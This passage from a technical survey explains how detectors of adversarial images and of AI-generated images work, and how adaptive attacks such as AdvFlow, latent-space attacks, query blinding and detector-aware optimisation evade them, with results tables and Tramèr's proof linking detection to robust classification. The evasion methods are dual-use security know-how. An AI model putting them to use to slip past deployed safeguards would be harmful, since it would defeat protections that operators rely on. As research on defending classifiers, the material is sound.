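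The test set contained 300 images from Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 100 real photographs. Only the generated images were attacked. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random generated image a more suspicious score than a random real one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC of AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD generally fell to 0.5 or below once the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 3/255 or 4/255.

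The attacks also worked when the detector used a different VAE from the one under attack. Light JPEG compression or blurring helped the detectors a little, but stronger distortion made them worse again. The LPIPS attack was more effective than the attack on the codes, but at 3/255 it also changed the images more, with an LPIPS distance from the original of about 0.38 compared with 0.24.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tended to score the attacked images as more real than the photographs, because they had become harder to reconstruct. Adding an upper threshold on reconstruction error might catch the most extreme ones. But the attacker could stop as soon as the error reached the range of ordinary photographs, so the added threshold would probably give only limited protection.

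In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE. They set up each method for four image generators, making 12 detectors, and tested each on 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images. They perturbed both kinds of image to make the detectors misclassify them. With full access to the detector and a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack reduced accuracy to almost 0% in every case. This is below the 50% expected from guessing because the attacker could choose the detector's answer for nearly every image.

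Jiang and colleagues also attacked detectors whose method and training images they treated as unknown, using perturbations built against another detector. Average accuracy fell to between 49% and 52%, which they fairly describe as a loss of all ability to distinguish real from generated images. The detectors tended to label every image real or every image generated, so either all of the generated images got through or none did, rather than half. An attacker who can't test the detector wouldn't know which to expect.

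Random noise of the same maximum size reduced accuracy less than the attacks did, so the attacks don't work just by degrading the image. With this noise added to images from Flux, DIRE kept an accuracy of about 85% and LaRE² about 75%.

Jiang and colleagues then tried two standard defences. Purification with a diffusion model left accuracy near 50% in most cases, even though the attacker hadn't prepared for it. It also reduced accuracy on clean images to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. Purification sends real photographs through a generative model, which removes much of the difference that the detectors measure.

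After adversarial training, DIRE's accuracy under attack was at most 3.4%, while LaRE² reached 23% to 39% on three of the generators and 90.3% on Flux. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much an attack changes the features each detector uses. For DIRE, the change was about 90% as large as the original reconstruction error, leaving little of the original signal. The Flux result is an exception to their general conclusion that these detectors are fundamentally difficult to defend, though they tested it with only one strong white-box attack.

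Neither study combined these attacks with an attack on an object classifier. To hide a decoded adversarial example, an attacker would have to raise its reconstruction error into the normal range while ensuring that the classifier still mislabels it. Carlini and Wagner met two similar conditions against MagNet with changes of only about two brightness steps, so the combination seems feasible.

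## Screening by classifier features, trained detectors and batch tests

A reconstruction test checks an image with a separate generative model, but a defender can also use the classifier under attack. Before it outputs probabilities, the classifier computes hundreds of intermediate numbers, called features, and an attack that changes the label has to change some of them too. A defender can compare one image's features with those of clean images, train a detector on examples of attacks, or test many images together.

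### Squeezed inputs, class averages and neighbours

In feature squeezing, the defender simplifies the image's pixels and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. The "features" in the name are these pixels, not the classifier's internal features. Ways to simplify them include rounding brightness values to fewer levels and replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The score is the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities, which lies between 0 and 2. For example, a clean image whose probabilities go from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.93 and 0.07 scores 0.04, while an adversarial image whose probabilities go from 0.20 and 0.80 to 0.70 and 0.30 scores 1.0.

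Rounding 256 brightness levels to 8 leaves levels about 36 steps apart. If brightness values are evenly spread, a change of 8 steps alters the rounded value of only about 22% of pixels and disappears from the rest. A median filter removes isolated specks. Neither method does much to a smooth change over a wide area, the kind Latent Transfer Attack makes, so feature squeezing would probably work less well against a decoder's output.

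The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features are from the average features of each class. If φ(x) is the feature vector, μ_c the average for class c and Σ the covariance matrix of the features within classes, the score is

M(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which clean images vary little. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 2 within a class and another, uncorrelated feature has a standard deviation of 0.5. An image 2 units from the class average in the first feature scores (2/2)² = 1, while an image 2 units away in the second scores (2/0.5)² = 16. The detector usually computes these scores at several layers and feeds them to a small classifier trained on clean and adversarial examples.

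Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how quickly an image gains neighbours as the search radius grows. On a flat surface, doubling the radius gives four times as many neighbours, while in ten dimensions it gives 1,024 times as many. With distances r₁ to r_k from an image's features to those of its k nearest neighbours, the usual estimate is

LID(x) = −1 / ( (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ).

Four neighbours at distances 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give an estimated local intrinsic dimension of 1.7. Distances of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give 10.5, because nearly all the neighbours are close to the edge of the search region. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that this dimension is higher around adversarial examples than clean ones. An image pushed off the data manifold can differ from its neighbours in more directions than one that lies on it.

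### AdvFlow against feature-based detectors

*AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) tested whether an attack could avoid these signs by staying close to the distribution of clean images. The attack searches the latent space of a normalizing flow trained on clean images and needs only the target classifier's output probabilities.

The attacker runs the flow backwards to find the photograph's code, then draws a group of random codes z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, centred near that code. The flow turns each code into an image x′, which the attacker clips to the perturbation budget and submits to the victim. The loss L(x′) is low when the victim is close to a mistake. The attacker then updates the mean by

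μ ← μ − α · average of L(x′) · (z − μ) / σ²,

where α is the step size. Codes with a high loss push the mean away and codes with a low loss pull it closer, once the attacker has rescaled the losses to average zero.

For comparison, Dolatabadi and colleagues used NATTACK, an ordinary black-box attack that runs the same kind of search on pixels. They tested the Mahalanobis and LID detectors and Res-Flow, which models the features with a normalizing flow instead of class averages. They did not test feature squeezing. They trained the detectors on 10% of the adversarial, noisy and clean images, so the training data apparently included examples of the attack used in the test. The table gives detection accuracy, with AUROC in brackets as a percentage.

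| Images | Detector | NATTACK | AdvFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 72.1% (78.7) | 55.7% (57.6) |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 95.6% (98.0) | 62.2% (66.9) |
| CIFAR-10 | Res-Flow | 94.6% (97.9) | 62.6% (67.0) |
| House numbers | LID | 55.6% (57.7) | 58.2% (61.1) |
| House numbers | Mahalanobis | 68.2% (73.2) | 60.9% (64.7) |
| House numbers | Res-Flow | 64.5% (69.7) | 61.1% (64.7) |

On CIFAR-10, AdvFlow brought two nearly perfect detectors much closer to chance. On house-number images, the detectors were already weak against NATTACK, and LID detected AdvFlow slightly more often than NATTACK. These results support the claim that searching in latent space makes an attack harder to detect, but the effect was large on only one data set.

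Dolatabadi and colleagues attribute the effect to the structure of the perturbation. A small change δ_z to the code changes the image by approximately J·δ_z, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the flow's output with respect to the code. Independent changes to the code's entries therefore become correlated changes to pixels, which follow edges and shapes instead of looking like static.

Links between pixels can't be the whole explanation, because the same formula holds for a flow with random weights. When Dolatabadi and colleagues ran AdvFlow with such an untrained flow on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 99.5%, higher than against NATTACK. The links helped AdvFlow evade detection only after the flow had been trained on natural images. The researchers also found that AdvFlow's images lay closer to clean ones in the flow's latent space, but this is weaker evidence, since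 the attack searches near the clean image's code in that space.

AdvFlow needed more queries than NATTACK against undefended classifiers, averaging 949 compared with 238 on CIFAR-10 and 1,572 compared with 409 on images of house numbers. Against adversarially trained classifiers, it needed fewer queries than NATTACK, but both attacks succeeded only about 35% to 51% of the time.

### Why detectors of gradient noise miss a generator's output

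A detector can also learn from examples of attacks. The fast gradient sign method raises or lowers nearly every pixel by the maximum amount allowed, which leaves a faint speckle in smooth areas such as clear sky and blank walls. Photographs rarely have this speckle, so a detector trained on these examples can do well by relying on it.

*Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one that built the malicious decoder) reports that generators change edges and prominent objects most and backgrounds least. Baluja and Fischer had earlier seen the same pattern in a photograph of a dog. A detector trained to look for speckle in the sky finds little there, and the changes around the dog's face are mixed with real detail.

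In tests on 100 ImageNet classes, EPSAD, a detector that uses a diffusion model, had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for every gradient attack but 0.47 for DiffAttack and 0.15 for Diff-PGD, both of which use diffusion models. A score of 0.15 means that the detector usually rated the adversarial image as cleaner than the clean one. This is probably because a diffusion model produced the adversarial images, so another diffusion model detects little abnormal in them, the same reason that some decoded images reconstruct too well. Reversing the detector's scores would raise the AUROC for Diff-PGD to 0.85, but the detector would then miss gradient attacks.

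### Perturbation Forgery

Wang and colleagues designed Perturbation Forgery to train a detector to detect many kinds of attack without training on each one. The method makes artificial training examples in three stages.

It begins with 1,000 perturbations from the fast gradient sign method. The defender estimates their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, treating the noise as if it followed a normal distribution. For each training batch i, the defender then shifts this distribution at random:

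μᵢ = μ + αᵢmᵢ, Σᵢ = Σ + βᵢVᵢ.

Here mᵢ and Vᵢ are a random vector and a random matrix, and αᵢ and βᵢ are random sizes within fixed limits.

Next, the defender restricts the noise to where a generator would put it. One model finds the most prominent object in the photograph, and another finds the regions that most affect a classifier's answer. A mask then keeps only the points within these areas where brightness changes sharply.

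Finally, the defender draws noise from the shifted distribution, multiplies it by the mask and adds it to half the images in the batch, then trains a neural network to distinguish these from the untouched half. Because the altered images needn't mislead any classifier, the detector learns to recognise a type of noise rather than classification errors.

The theoretical case for this method is a covering argument:

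1. The perturbations made by each attack follow a roughly normal distribution.
2. Attacks with the same kind of budget have similar means and standard deviations, so their distributions all lie within some distance of the one for the fast gradient sign method.
3. Enough random shifts of that distribution will cover this whole neighbourhood.
4. A detector that separates the neighbourhood from natural images will therefore catch attacks it has never seen.

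The assumption of normality is doubtful because the fast gradient sign method moves most pixels by exactly +ε or −ε, which is far from a normal distribution. The argument also leaves the required width of the neighbourhood unspecified. A neighbourhood wide enough to include the faintest attacks also includes noise so weak that no detector could distinguish the result from a clean photograph. The argument doesn't cover unrestricted adversarial examples, because they have no perturbation budget and may have no original image to subtract.

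The test results are stronger than the theory. Wang and colleagues used a budget of 4/255 for every attack that has one. The table gives AUROC on the ImageNet photographs. SPAD is another detector trained on artificially altered images, and DIRE is the detector of AI-generated images based on reconstruction error. The CDA attack uses the cross-domain generator trained on paintings or cartoons.

| Attack | Perturbation Forgery | EPSAD | SPAD | DIRE |
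|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attacks (range over eight) | 0.986–0.994 | 0.992–1.000 | 0.981–0.989 | not reported |
| CDA (GAN) | 0.988 | 0.967 | 0.939 | 0.898 |
| TTP (GAN) | 0.968 | 0.700 | 0.906 | 0.910 |
| M3D (GAN) | 0.936 | 0.727 | 0.898 | 0.913 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 0.922 | 0.470 | 0.886 | 0.910 |
| Diff-PGD (diffusion) | 0.922 | 0.151 | 0.888 | 0.914 |

Perturbation Forgery scored highest on every generative attack, though it beat DIRE by only about 0.01 on the diffusion attacks. It processed 100 images in about 5 seconds, compared with 397 seconds for EPSAD.

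A small drop in AUROC can mean many more missed attacks. If the scores of clean and adversarial images were normally distributed with equal variance, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would catch about 88% of attacks at an AUROC of 0.993 and about 38% at 0.922.

The masks account for most of Perturbation Forgery's success on generative attacks. Without the step that keeps only sharp changes in brightness, the AUROC fell to 0.72 for TTP, 0.70 for M3D, 0.52 for DiffAttack and 0.55 for Diff-PGD. It stayed at 0.99 for CDA, whose noise covers more of the image. The random shifts alone therefore didn't cover most of these attacks, although the covering argument suggests they should. The masks helped because they reflect where generators tend to put their changes, and they may work less well on a generator that puts them elsewhere. Latent Transfer Attack, for example, makes smooth, broad changes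 that don't match the masks well, and nobody appears to have tried Perturbation Forgery on it.

The detector also performed well when the attacker had access to both it and the classifier, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.92 on CIFAR-10. But when Zhou and colleagues used a Carlini–Wagner attack with 200 steps per image to mislead the classifier and avoid the detector, Perturbation Forgery caught none of the images. The average L2 change was only 0.072 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, or about a third of one brightness step per value, so some of these images might lose their adversarial effect when saved in an ordinary file. Still, the earlier test used much shorter attacks and probably overstated the detector's robustness.

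Newer detectors aren't necessarily tested against the same range of attacks. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) detects adversarial inputs from the power a small processor uses while running the classifier. It records this power for known clean inputs, then tests statistically whether a new input's power use differs. Over 318,400 inputs, it missed 40 adversarial examples and raised no false alarms. But all the attacks were versions of the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and Carlini–Wagner. AdvScan relies on adversarial inputs causing unusual activity in the network, and an attack that stays close to clean data might cause less.

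### Testing a batch of inputs

A sign of attack that is too weak to be useful in one image may be clear across fifty. A batch test collects incoming images and compares them with a reference set of clean images, using a two-sample test to check whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

The defender chooses a statistic T that measures the difference between the batch and a set of reference images. To find out how large T gets by chance, they mix the two sets, divide the mixture at random into new sets of the original sizes and compute T again. After many repetitions, they raise an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. If the batch is clean, the original division is as likely as any other, so a false alarm happens at most 5% of the time. This guarantee requires no assumption about the attack and holds for any T, but the choice of T affects how often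 the test detects an attack.

Most earlier tests used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Given a function k that is large for similar inputs, its squared value is

average k within the reference set + average k within the batch − 2 × average k between them.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can reveal any difference between distributions, given a suitable kernel and unlimited data. Zhou and colleagues argue that in small batches it responds mainly to a shift in the average and can miss a change in spread. Their test, USAD, combines two other statistics, both computed from the classifier's features just before its final layer.

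Variance discrepancy compares how spread out the reference set and the batch are. With the similarity function used here, the spread V of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between its members, and the statistic is (V_reference − V_batch)². If the clean reference images have an average similarity of 0.6 and the batch has 0.3, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.7, and the statistic is 0.09. Because the difference is squared, a batch that is more uniform than the reference set raises the statistic as much as one that is more varied by the same amount.

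Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy compares two sets of images by how stable their features are under random noise. The defender makes 200 copies of each image, adds different noise to each copy and computes the covariance matrix of the resulting features, which records how far and in which directions they move. Adversarial examples often lie near a decision boundary, where a little noise is expected to move their features more. The statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets' matrices.

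USAD puts the two statistics in a vector t and computes tᵀS⁻¹t, where S is their covariance matrix on clean data. Weighting by S⁻¹ avoids double-counting evidence that the two statistics share.

The table shows how often each test detected a batch made entirely of adversarial CIFAR-10 images, produced by projected gradient descent with a budget of 4/255. SAMMD and MMD-DUAL are earlier tests based on MMD.

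| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 30 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 29.2% | 48.6% | 65.0% | 83.2% |
| MMD-DUAL | 75.2% | 97.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Covariance discrepancy alone | 48.6% | 82.8% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Variance discrepancy alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ten images were enough for USAD, while SAMMD missed one batch in six even with fifty. But USAD's perfect score depends on the classifier and the attack. With a different network trained on the same data, USAD detected 86% of 50-image batches from another iterative gradient attack at the same perturbation budget. With a budget of 1/255, it detected 66% of 50-image batches from projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10 and 22% on ImageNet.

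An attacker who knows about the test can try to keep the test statistic low while misleading the classifier. With ten images, this cut variance discrepancy's detection rate from 100% to 18.6%, but USAD's was still 81.8%, because stability under noise is harder to imitate. The adaptive Carlini–Wagner attack that defeated Perturbation Forgery reduced USAD's rate to 44.8%, even with 50 images.

None of the attacks in Zhou and colleagues' experiments uses a generative model. They expect adversarial images to lie off the data manifold and close to a decision boundary, so USAD might be less effective on images that lack either property. AdvFlow is designed to keep adversarial images close to the manifold, and attacks designed to cause confident mistakes move images further from the boundary.

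Batch testing should be well suited to detecting a malicious decoder, because the decoder alters every image and so the whole batch is adversarial. If the attack is targeted, the classifier gives nearly all the images the same label, which would probably make their features much less varied than usual. The defender would need reference images from a trusted decoder.

### Mixed batches and harmless changes

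An outside attacker's images usually arrive among many harmless ones. When 20 of the 50 images in a batch were adversarial, with a budget of 4/255, USAD raised an alarm 90% of the time. With 10 of 50, its detection rate fell to 35%, while variance discrepancy alone reached 77.8%. USAD combines variance discrepancy with another statistic, which can evidently weaken the test when it adds more noise than evidence.

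Zhou and colleagues also tested smaller shares with a stronger attack, at 8/255, and larger batches. The reference set had 100 images throughout.

| Adversarial share | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| 1% | 4.4% (no adversarial images) | 6.1% | 6.7% |

At 1% and 2%, the rates are close to the 5% that false alarms alone would produce. Their analysis explains why a longer wait helps so little. With n reference images and m images in the batch, the effective sample size is

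N = nm / (n + m).

If a share η of the batch is adversarial, reliable detection requires Nη² to exceed a threshold that depends on the attack, where N is the effective number of samples. Halving the share therefore requires about four times as many effective samples. With 100 reference images, N is 33 for a batch of 50 and only 91 for a batch of 1,000. N cannot exceed 100 however large the batch, so the defender would have to enlarge the reference set as well.

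An alarm from a batch test doesn't identify which images are adversarial. Zhou and colleagues show how to rank the images for inspection by their contribution to the test statistics, but the false-alarm guarantee applies only to the batch as a whole.

An alarm doesn't show that anyone attacked the system, because the test checks for a change in the distribution, which harmless events can also cause. Zhou and colleagues tried CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of photographs chosen to resemble CIFAR-10. Variance discrepancy flagged 9.75% of these clean batches and covariance discrepancy flagged 7.77%, compared with the intended 5%.

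This was a mild shift. In the factory, a new lamp or camera could alter every photograph, and so could a production run of a single type of part. Fifty nearly identical parts would vary much less than a varied reference set, and variance discrepancy would respond to that as it would to an attack. The shuffling procedure would still be working correctly, because its guarantee covers only batches drawn from the same distribution as the reference set.

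A defender can allow for known harmless changes in the data. When Zhou and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches caused an alarm, the two statistics still detected more than 99.5% of batches attacked at 4/255. But the defender needs examples of the harmless change in advance, and a threshold loose enough for a large change would let weaker attacks through.

### Detecting repeated queries

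*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed watching for the process of making an adversarial image, whereas the detectors described so far look for signs of an attack in the finished image. To make one, an attacker who estimates gradients from queries has to send many near copies of the same picture.

A detector of this kind is called stateful because its output depends on past inputs. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes it as having a feature extractor, a store of previous queries and a similarity threshold. The detector compares each new query with the stored ones, and a close match can lead the operator to reject the query or ban the account. The 2019 detector uses a neural network to turn each image into a vector and measures the distance to its nearest neighbours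 in the store. *Blacklight* (2020) instead moves a small window across the image, computes a hash of each section, and treats two images as near copies if they share enough hashes.

*Blacklight* reduced the success rate of leading black-box attacks to as low as 0% in some tests. It criticises the 2019 detector for clearing its memory after every detection, which lets a persistent attacker continue from several accounts. Chen, Carlini and Wagner had themselves shown that attackers could disguise their queries, which they called query blinding. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes later attacks that adjust the direction and size of each step so that no two queries fall within the threshold.

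Similar images can also be harmless. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, and the factory's photographs of identical parts would cause the same problem. The paper also discusses looking for accounts that send many inputs for which the classifier's two highest probabilities are almost equal. Such inputs lie near a decision boundary, where many query attacks make many of their queries, but by the time an account has sent enough of them to be noticed, the attacker may be close to success.

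These detectors should catch the query-guided diffusion attack of Chen and colleagues, because it makes up to 720 queries for one photograph, all showing nearly the same scene. The decoded images may differ in fine detail across the whole picture, so comparing learned features might work better than comparing exact pixel patterns. AdvFlow has the same weakness, even though it largely evaded the feature-based detectors on CIFAR-10.

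An attack generator trained offline leaves no series of similar queries in the victim's store. The attacker trains it against a surrogate classifier, then submits each finished image once. Two successive submissions can show a dog and a bridge, with nothing in the store resembling either. A latent search guided by a surrogate's gradients also leaves no such series, even if it takes hundreds of steps, because the victim receives only the final image.

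The defender may still be able to detect the attack while it is being prepared. Some methods build the surrogate by sending the victim model queries that are each a slight change to an earlier one, and a stateful detector can recognise this pattern. AdvGAN's stronger black-box version also needed repeated queries to its target during training. An attacker who uses a public classifier as the surrogate doesn't need these queries, but must rely on the adversarial examples transferring to the victim model.

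## What limits every input detector

A detection rate describes how a detector did against particular attacks, but people use such rates to support three claims of increasing strength:

- The detector catches the kinds of attack that its designers trained or tuned it on.
- It also catches kinds of attack that they didn't use.
- It keeps working when the attacker knows about it and tries to avoid it.

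A detector can do well on unfamiliar attacks and still fail against an attacker who knows about it. Perturbation Forgery, for example, did well against generative attacks that weren't used in its training, but caught none of the images that Zhou and colleagues had optimised to evade it.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Against a detector, the attacker includes the detector's score in the search for an adversarial example, looking for an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector scores as normal. This is often possible because the classifier's output and the detector's score depend on the same pixels, and the attacker can compute how each pixel affects either one.

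### Ten detectors in 2017

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows how the defender trained the detector, but has to train a copy on other data. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters.

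Three of the detectors use principal component analysis (PCA), which describes an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much their weights vary across the data. The table shows the results for targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with its parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | Catches 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeds, with changes 10% larger |
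| Separate network that examines pixels | Catches 98% on MNIST | Always succeeds, with changes about 10% larger |
| Network that examines inner layers | Catches 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Succeeds, with changes 34% larger but still invisible |
| PCA of the image | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds by leaving the later patterns alone |
| Classifier limited to a few PCA patterns | Not reported | Succeeds more easily than against an ordinary convolutional network |
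| PCA of inner layers | Catches 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | Not needed |
| Maximum mean discrepancy on a batch | Misses 100 MNIST images or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Not needed |
| Density of features near training images | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on MNIST, with changes 86% larger |
| Disagreement when parts of the network switch off at random (dropout) | Catches 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time, with changes 80% larger on MNIST and about five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
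| Blurring the image | Undoes 80% of low-confidence attacks | Succeeds with no larger changes |

Carlini and Wagner judged six of the ten detectors much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use. Many of the original tests had used weak attacks. For example, the network that examines inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. The two detectors at the top of the table worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they could catch 70% of attacks only by also flagging 40% of clean images.

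PCA of the image detected adversarial examples on MNIST because the dataset's creators centred each digit in a larger frame, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. Adversarial examples usually have faint nonzero values there. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged, and CIFAR-10 images have no such border.

Keeping the detector's parameters secret made little difference. Carlini and Wagner tested this on the extra-class detector by giving the attacker and the defender separate halves of the training data. Adversarial examples made against the attacker's copy succeeded against the defender's 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

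The dropout detector was the hardest to defeat. It still caught 60% of the images in an initial adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to their attack's objective, which combined quantities of very different sizes and so guided the search poorly. They then succeeded by searching for images that misled many fixed random versions of the network at once. If they had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have looked fairly robust.

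They concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. They thought randomness was the most promising direction and found that adding a detection network was the least effective approach. They also concluded that batch tests wouldn't work without significant changes. USAD, which compares classifier features, has since done much better, though an adaptive attack still gets past it more than half the time.

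### Later adaptive attacks

Other defences have since failed in the same way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on making gradients hard to use, and it at least partly bypassed all seven. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that a later study broke all thirteen defences from 2018 to 2020 that it examined. Many of these defences were meant to classify adversarial images correctly rather than detect them.

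Adversarial training has resisted attacks better, but it scales poorly to large models and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of an image, comes with a proof of robustness, but the proof usually covers only changes smaller than those an attacker can make unnoticed.

A standard set of strong attacks can't replace an attack designed for the defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined a classifier on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. AutoAttack, a standard set, succeeded on at most 52% of images, while a tailored attack succeeded on more than 85%. The paper also warns that attacks can contain mistakes. In one evaluation, the perturbation could grow by another 8/255 at every stage and so exceed the attack's own budget.

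### Detectors under adaptive attack in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2017 study on a similar scale with recent detectors. The latest systematic comparison is in *Learning to Verify* by Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), who also propose their own detector. They used CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which both contain photographs in ten classes, and a set of house-number photographs. They attacked each detector through its own score, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that each detector accepted.

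| Detector's score | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy, computed from all the logits | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Small classifier trained on inner activity | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the four standard detectors had AUROCs of at most 0.03, so they nearly always scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones.

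The verifier is a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier. During training, it sees images optimised to mislead both networks and learns to give their original labels. It flags an image if it assigns a low probability to the classifier's label. At Vashagh and Razavi-Far's threshold, it flags a little over 5% of clean images. Nearly all of its advantage comes from training on these adaptive attacks. In a test on CIFAR-10, removing this training raised the share of accepted attacks from 53.8% to 99.8%.

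Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tried to make the training attacks resemble the target class inside the network. This improved accuracy on clean images but made the verifier slightly easier to evade. The verifier accepted 57.2% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with this change and 51.1% without it.

The verifier did about equally well against two attack procedures not used in its training. But both used the same norm and budget as the training attack, so they weren't very different from it. An attack limited to an L2 size of 3.0 evaded the verifier 95.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on house numbers, but 37.6% on STL-10.

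The size of the images may explain the exception. On CIFAR-10, changing each of an image's 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a change with an L2 norm of 1.74, so an L2 limit of 3.0 allows larger changes than any in the verifier's training. STL-10 photographs have 27,648 values at their original size, so the same change per value has an L2 norm of 5.2, well above the limit.

*RAID* (2025) reports that detectors of AI-generated images are also generally not robust when the attacker has full access, consistent with the near-total failures that Jiang and colleagues found.

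### Tramèr's theorem

This record might mean only that nobody has found the right design yet. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a more general reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. It proves that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier, which has been very hard to do.

Let g be a classifier with a detector attached, so that for any input it either returns a label or rejects the input. Let d be a measure of distance. For an image x with true label y, g is robust at distance ε if

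- g returns y for x itself, and
- for every input within distance ε of x, g either returns y or rejects it.

The condition on x rules out a detector that simply rejects everything.

The theorem states that if g is robust at distance ε on a certain share of images, there is a classifier h, which never rejects anything, that labels at least the same share correctly after any change of up to ε/2. Given an input x̂, h works as follows:

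1. Run g on x̂. If g returns a label, return that label.
2. If g rejects x̂, search all inputs within distance ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and return its label.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

To prove the theorem, take an image x on which g is robust at ε, and suppose an attacker changes it to x̂, with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε/2.

If g accepts x̂, its label must be y, because x̂ lies within ε of x.

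If g rejects x̂, the search always finds an accepted input. The original image x is within ε/2 of x̂, and g accepts x. The search might find a different accepted input x′, but by the triangle inequality

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ also lies within ε of x. Within that distance, g either returns y or rejects, and it didn't reject x′, so it labels x′ as y. In both cases h returns the right label, which completes the proof. On clean images, h is at least as accurate as g, since it copies every label that g returns.

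Suppose brightness values run from 0 to 255 and g is robust at 8/255 on a photograph of a cat. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 raises one pixel from 100 to 104 and makes similar changes elsewhere, and g rejects the result. The classifier h then searches the images whose values are all within 4 steps of the altered ones, so this pixel can be anything from 100 to 108. The original photograph is among these images. If the search instead stops at an accepted image in which the pixel is 108, the pixel is 8 steps from its original value. That is still within the distance where any image g accepts is labeled a cat.

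Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If a code can detect a certain number of errors in a message, a receiver can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

The reverse also holds. One can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. Suppose an attacker moves an image x, with true label y, by up to ε to x̂. For the norms used here, a point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The robust classifier labels this point y because it is close to x. The detector accepts x̂ only if every point within ε/2 of x̂ has the same label as x̂. The halfway point is one of these, so that label must be y. The detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, which lowers its accuracy.

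### What published detectors implied

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For most of them, he estimated robust accuracy by subtracting from 100% the false-alarm rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate. He then compared the result with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at half the distance. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any then known. The table shows five of them.

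| Detector | Data set | Claimed distance | Robust accuracy implied at half that distance | Best classifier at half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | L2 of 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Deep Bayes | CIFAR-10 | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2 of 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

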